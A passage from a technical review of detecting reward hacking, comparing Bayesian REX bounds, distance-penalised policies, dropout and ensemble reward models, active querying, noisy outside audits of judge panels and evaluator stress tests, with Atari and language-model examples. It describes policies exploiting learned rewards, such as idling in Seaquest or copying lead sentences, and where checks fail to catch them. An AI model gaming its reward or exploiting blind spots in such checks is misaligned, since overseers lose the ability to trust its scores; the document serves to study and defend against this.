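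The requirement is hard to meet. Suppose $\pi$ spends half its time in a situation where the reference policy spends 1% of its time. Then $\chi^2$ is about 24, and with $r = 0.5$ the proxy gain has to exceed 4.3 standard deviations, while the largest gain any proxy could show for such a shift is 4.9. If the reference policy never enters the situation, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. With the Breakout demonstrators as the reference, there would therefore be no guarantee for a policy that hits the top bricks.

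This bound has much the same form as $m_\pi - 1.645\,s_\pi$, an estimate of value minus a penalty for distance. But failing to get a positive bound doesn't mark a policy as an exploit, because the theorem only gives a guarantee for policies that stay close. Laidlaw and colleagues' distance counts every new state and action as unfamiliar, while the posterior's distance counts only new combinations of features. Using features allows a policy to pass in new situations that resemble old ones. This could reduce false alarms, but it also allowed the idle Seaquest policy to pass.

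Liu and colleagues looked for the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. Writing $g$ for the proxy gain $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]$, they find that the gain in true reward is at least

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

This bound is tighter, but it is positive under the same condition, $g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so it clears the same policies. Both bounds also require a value for $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to choose the best value.

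Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, partly because the general worst case can be too conservative. It did best when the evaluation used the same features. On rewards with features that training had left out, its performance declined, while the general version's hardly changed. Assuming a set of features brings the same risk here as in Bayesian REX.

Experiments with Laidlaw and colleagues' bound suggest one reason comparing actions can fail. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, which saves money under the proxy. Its actions look almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. When the researchers penalised differences in actions, the trained policy did no better than the reference policy. When they penalised differences in the states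 and actions visited, its true reward rose from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action differences can guarantee an improvement in general.

Staying near the reference policy sacrifices some of the possible improvement, and the amount varies by task. The best penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but about 20% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward.

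The distance is also hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and calculate the divergence from its output. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained, so the resulting policies still spent time in places that the reference policy never visited. More training reduced the problem. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, the network detected no such places, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events.

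### Dropout and ensembles instead of a posterior

Some of these errors might come from how Bayesian REX samples rewards. Brown and colleagues repeated the evaluations with 50 dropout versions of a reward network and with an ensemble of five networks.

Dropout caught No-Op in Beam Rider but missed it in three other games:

| Game | Policy D, mean and bound | No-Op, mean and bound |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 56.0, 28.5 | 6,050.7, 3,912.4 |
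| Enduro | 663.3, 422.3 | 1,084.1, 849.8 |
| Seaquest | 279.6, 214.2 | 16,211.1, 10,478.5 |

Episode length can't explain the miss in Enduro, because No-Op's episodes are slightly shorter than D's there. The dropout reward functions assign more reward to driving slowly at the back of the race than to passing cars. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the spread of dropout predictions doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate, so it may not measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data at all.

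The ensemble gave No-Op, the idle policy, the lowest mean in all five games, but in Seaquest and Breakout it also gave the highest mean to policy A, the weakest checkpoint. Its rewards there seem to penalise long games, good or bad, so No-Op may have scored lowest in those two only because its games are the longest.

In Beam Rider, the ensemble's mean ranks the checkpoints correctly but its bound doesn't. Policy D has a bound of −304.0 and policy A has −119.5, although D scores almost six times as many points. This may be partly because the bound mixes variation between games with uncertainty about the reward, so a strong policy whose games vary a lot will look risky. The researchers subtracted each network's average for policy A from all of that network's predictions, so every network gives A an average of exactly zero, and A's bound must come from variation between games.

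The published tables are enough for a rough count of the rule's errors. The count covers every policy whose mean is higher than those of all four checkpoints, since it would seem the best choice. Such a policy counts as an exploit if its true score is below that of policy D, the reference.

| Reward functions | Exploits flagged | Better policies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 2020 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
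| Posterior, 2019 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| Dropout | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Ensemble of five | none to flag | 4 of 5 |

Together, the two versions of the posterior flag two of the seven exploits and two of the eleven policies that play better than policy D. Some of the missed exploits are mild. In the 2019 version, an agent trained on the most probable reward scored 1,842.6 points in Beam Rider, below policy D's 2,618.5 but above every demonstration. If the reference is the average demonstration rather than policy D, only the No-Op policies count as exploits, and the rule flags two of those four and two of the fourteen other policies. The cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and too similar, because they share games and demonstrations.

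## Whether new labels or outside checks can repair the posterior

Anyone watching would see that the idle Seaquest player isn't playing and that the Breakout MAP policy plays very well. One could therefore argue that the test's mistakes are easy to correct by asking a person. Brown and colleagues tried this in both games by ranking runs of the policies that the posterior had evaluated incorrectly, adding them to the demonstrations, and sampling the reward weights again.

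### Ranking the misjudged policies

In Breakout, they ranked one run of the MAP policy above all 12 demonstrations and one run of No-Op below them, which increased the number of pairs from 66 to 91. In Seaquest, they added a single 3,000-step segment of No-Op. The table gives each policy's mean and 5% lower bound before and after these additions.

| Game and policy | Before | After | True score |
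|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, A | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, D | 13.9, 6.2 | 26.3, 17.1 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, MAP | 98.2, −370.2 | 606.8, 289.1 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, No-Op | 41.2, 1.0 | −5.0, −13.5 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest, A | 24.3, 10.8 | 0.5, −0.5 | 338.6 |
| Seaquest, C | 56.0, 25.4 | 3.8, 2.1 | 872.2 |
| Seaquest, D | 55.8, 25.3 | 3.2, 1.5 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest, No-Op | 2,471.6, 842.5 | −321.7, −578.2 | 0.0 |

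The new labels from three extra runs remove both mistakes. The MAP policy's bound is now far above every checkpoint's, so the rule no longer flags it. No-Op's mean is below every checkpoint's in both games, so someone choosing by the mean would not pick it.

However, Brown and colleagues evaluated the same policies they had just ranked. The reruns show that the posterior can incorporate a label, but not that a label about idling would help with some other exploit, such as steering around without ever firing. The researchers also don't report training new agents on the corrected rewards, where a new exploit would be most likely to appear.

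The Seaquest label also had a large effect on the ordinary policies. Policy D's mean fell by 94%, although the weight vectors are the same length as before, so nearly all the reward the samples had given to ordinary play must have come from features that idle play shares. D's mean is now slightly below C's, but their true scores are so close that this difference may not mean much.

The negative values for No-Op in Breakout are also a little puzzling. The prior excludes weights that give the lowest-ranked run a negative return, and after the new label that run is No-Op's, so the published method cannot produce a clearly negative value for it. The researchers must have relaxed the prior or kept applying it to the original worst demonstration, but they don't mention a change.

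### Who chooses what to label

The defenders' reply works as intended in Breakout. The posterior was uncertain about the MAP policy's value, the rule flagged the policy, and a person following the test would have known to examine it. A label then resolved that uncertainty.

The Seaquest label, by contrast, contradicted the posterior. If No-Op's values were roughly Gaussian, fewer than 1% of the reward samples gave it a negative value before the label, and about 98% did afterwards. The test had given no reason to ask for this label, because No-Op had passed. Brown and colleagues describe no procedure for choosing which runs to rank. They knew from the game score that idling earns nothing, but a user without the true reward would have had to suspect the idle policy already to ask for the label.

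No-Op's mean was 44 times policy D's, and anyone about to use the policy with the highest mean would presumably watch it first. Brown and colleagues say the Seaquest result motivates keeping a human in the loop, which seems right as advice about the whole procedure. But in this case the high mean prompts the inspection, and the lower bound adds no further reason for it.

Inspection also works only if people judge well. They can easily see that a submarine is idle, but text is harder to judge. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and produced a model that just copied the opening sentences. The project's researchers thought labellers under time pressure had preferred copies because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. More labels from the same people, working in the same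 way, would have reinforced the mistake.

### Asking where the loss could be largest

People can label only a small number of runs, so the posterior needs to help pick out the useful ones. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to do this for a robot that learns from demonstrations. The robot takes the policy that is optimal for its most probable reward function and computes Brown and Niekum's bound on that policy's loss from each possible starting state. It then asks the demonstrator what to do in the state where the bound is highest. It adds the answer to its data and repeats these steps until the highest bound falls below a chosen threshold, such as 5% of the best achievable return. The robot can also act out a run from the riskiest state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts.

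Using the loss to choose queries avoids some pointless ones. In one small grid world, the reward for blue cells is unknown, but the robot must cross one from any of the rightmost states. An older method, which queries wherever the best action is most uncertain, made its second query beside a blue cell. The risk-aware method instead made a query about a yellow cell, where the answer could change what the robot does.

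Risk-aware questions had only a modest advantage over random ones in grid worlds where most states were informative. In a grid world with few informative states, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01. A rival method that maximises information about the reward learned more from each question, but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method. In a simulated table-setting task, the risk-aware robot placed a vase and a spoon more accurately than one that asked at random, and its 95% bound stayed above the actual worst error.

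In the grid worlds and the table-setting task, the robot's model could represent the true reward. The results show that a sound posterior can guide questions well, but they don't cover a posterior whose samples share an error. Suppose every reward sample overvalues survival and the robot has learned to idle. Its loss is then small under every sample, so it has no reason to ask about idling, and the demonstrations it has seen satisfy the stopping rule. The Seaquest posterior came close to this, since a full idle game was consistently worth far more under its samples than a good ordinary one.

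### Disagreement and error in language reward models

Gleave and Irving ran an early test of the same idea on language models, to see whether a reward-model ensemble could choose which summaries of Reddit posts people should compare. They built every member from the same pretrained model but gave each its own randomly initialized final layer and its own weighting of the data, in which each comparison counted either twice or not at all.

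The algorithm could see the labels of 4,096 comparisons out of about 93,000. For each choice, it drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that looked most informative. Gleave and Irving tried three rules:

- take the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to even;
- take the one on which the members' predictions vary most;
- pick a member at random and follow its highest predicted reward.

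None of these gave significantly better accuracy than choosing at random. Under the first rule, a prediction can be close to 50/50 when people are divided, and the model then learns little from another label. The second rule should avoid that problem because it uses only disagreement between members, but it did no better.

To test whether the disagreement itself was the problem, Gleave and Irving needed to know the true probabilities. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and generated labels from them for a new ensemble. They compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even the peak correlation explains only roughly 13% of the variation in error. The model used as the truth may have shared mistakes with the ensemble, and those would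 not have counted as errors.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separate pretraining makes ensembles more useful, which supports this. Gleave and Irving's experiment may also understate how useful disagreement is. It covered one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and it did not include training a policy against the ensemble, which might have produced outputs where disagreement is more informative. Earlier work on Atari games and simulated robots found that choosing comparisons by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

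Afrin and Shihab tried a version with a trained policy, running three rounds of Direct Preference Optimisation on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with pairs of the model's own answers. One version of the training used the prompts on which a panel of judges disagreed most, and the other used random prompts. They ran the comparison with three random seeds and scored the results with a judge from outside the panel. The disagreement version scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot is compatible with a useful benefit and with a small harm. An exact two-sided test gave a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three seeds.

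A larger study of the same design still wouldn't settle whether new labels can repair an error that all the judges share, because the labels in both versions came from the panel's average score. If every judge overrated long answers, the training data would have the same bias, however well the prompts were chosen.

### One outside measure and two

A label can correct a shared error only if it comes from somewhere else. Afrin and Shihab examine what happens when the outside source is itself noisy, as it nearly always is. Nobody observes an answer's true quality $q$, so someone auditing the panel subtracts an outside measure of quality instead, for example the score from a stronger judge. Suppose that this measure reads $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the judges' errors. Leaving aside constant offsets, the audit then records $e_j - \eta$ for judge $j$ instead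 of the true error $e_j$. For two judges,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_j - \eta)(e_k - \eta)\big] = \operatorname{Cov}(e_j, e_k) + \tau^2.$$

The noise adds the same amount to every judge's measured error, so it looks exactly like an error they all share. A panel with no shared error would appear to have one, and measuring the judges' disagreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves disagreement unchanged.

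A second measure, with its own independent noise, removes the distortion. Compare judge $j$ with one measure and judge $k$ with the other:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_j - \eta_1)(e_k - \eta_2)\big] = \operatorname{Cov}(e_j, e_k).$$

Afrin and Shihab checked this on a simulated panel of four judges whose average error had a true variance of 0.625. When the noise in the outside measures had a variance of 1, the estimate of the panel's variance was 1.626 with one measure and 0.623 with two. The simulation assumed independent noise, so it tests only the algebra.

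If the outside measures are not independent of the judges, the audit can miss a shared error that a policy could exploit. Suppose that all the judges and both outside measures overrate long answers by the same amount $h$. Then $h$ is part of $e_j$, $e_k$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and it cancels from both differences, so the audit would find no shared error.

Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families, one based on Llama 3 and the other on Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on answers to school mathematics problems and −0.21 on answers to open-ended prompts. On mathematics problems where at least one of eight answers was correct, the models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. So the scores are rather poor where we can check them, and they tend to contradict each other on open-ended prompts. Pairing a learned judge with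 an exact check of the answer is more credible, as Afrin and Shihab suggest. But where an exact check covers the whole task, one could often train on it instead of a learned reward.

### A certificate for the selected answer

Two suitable measures can also give a guarantee about the answer that a search selects. Afrin and Shihab limit all scores to between 0 and 1 and take two answers to each of $m$ problems. For each outside measure, they calculate how much the panel's measured error differs between the two answers, which removes anything that is the same for both. Call these differences $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Half the average of their product estimates the variance of the panel's error. Adding a margin for chance gives an upper limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

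$$v = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Delta_{1,i}\,\Delta_{2,i} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The 4 comes from multiplying the largest possible values of the two differences. If a search then picks the best-scoring of $K$ answers, its error (apart from constant offsets) is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log(K/\delta)} + \tfrac{2}{3}\log(K/\delta),$$

except with a further probability $\delta$. Unlike their earlier bound on search, this one doesn't assume that large errors are as rare as under a Gaussian.

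The certificate was tested on mathematics problems with $m = 80$ and $\delta = 0.025$, using an exact check of the answer as one of the two measures. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin was 0.61, about 36 times as large. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of answers, the bound exceeded the largest error that the scale allows, so the certificate was valid but gave no information.

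Afrin and Shihab estimate that shrinking the margin to the size of the variance would require about 100,000 pairs. A program could easily check that many mathematics answers, but Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 human comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work.

Even 100,000 pairs would not make this certificate useful. With 32 answers, the second term of the bound is 4.8 whatever the variance, which already exceeds the largest possible error of 2. Afrin and Shihab also use a tighter version, but it would still give about 2.9 with a known variance of 0.017. A useful guarantee would need a smaller range of possible errors or stronger assumptions about how rare large errors are.

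### Stress tests of the evaluator

Testing for a particular weakness may be easier than measuring the total error. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) proposes making controlled changes to features that a policy could exploit and checking how the score changes. If the score rises when only the formatting changes, the evaluator is rewarding the formatting. A policy's gain in score may then come from that weakness instead of better content.

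This could catch errors that the lower bound misses. In the earlier example where people overvalued polish, the suspect policy passed the flagging rule after 10,000 comparisons. Removing the polish from both policies' answers without changing the content would lower the suspect policy's mean from 50 to 0, but the honest policy's only from 35 to 30.

A similar test would have exposed the flaw in the Seaquest posterior. Idling earns as much learned reward per step as policy D's play, so replacing a stretch of play with idling would leave the learned reward almost unchanged, even though the player would stop scoring. The tester would only need to know that idling is worse, not the true value of either stretch. This takes much less knowledge than a full measure of quality, but it is still outside evidence, so the test doesn't conflict with the proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error.

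The tester must also be able to change one feature at a time. Shortening a run would lower the learned reward of a good Seaquest player too, because surviving is part of playing well. Someone has to decide which features to vary. Idling is an obvious candidate in an Atari game, but a policy trained against a reward model may exploit a feature nobody has thought to test.
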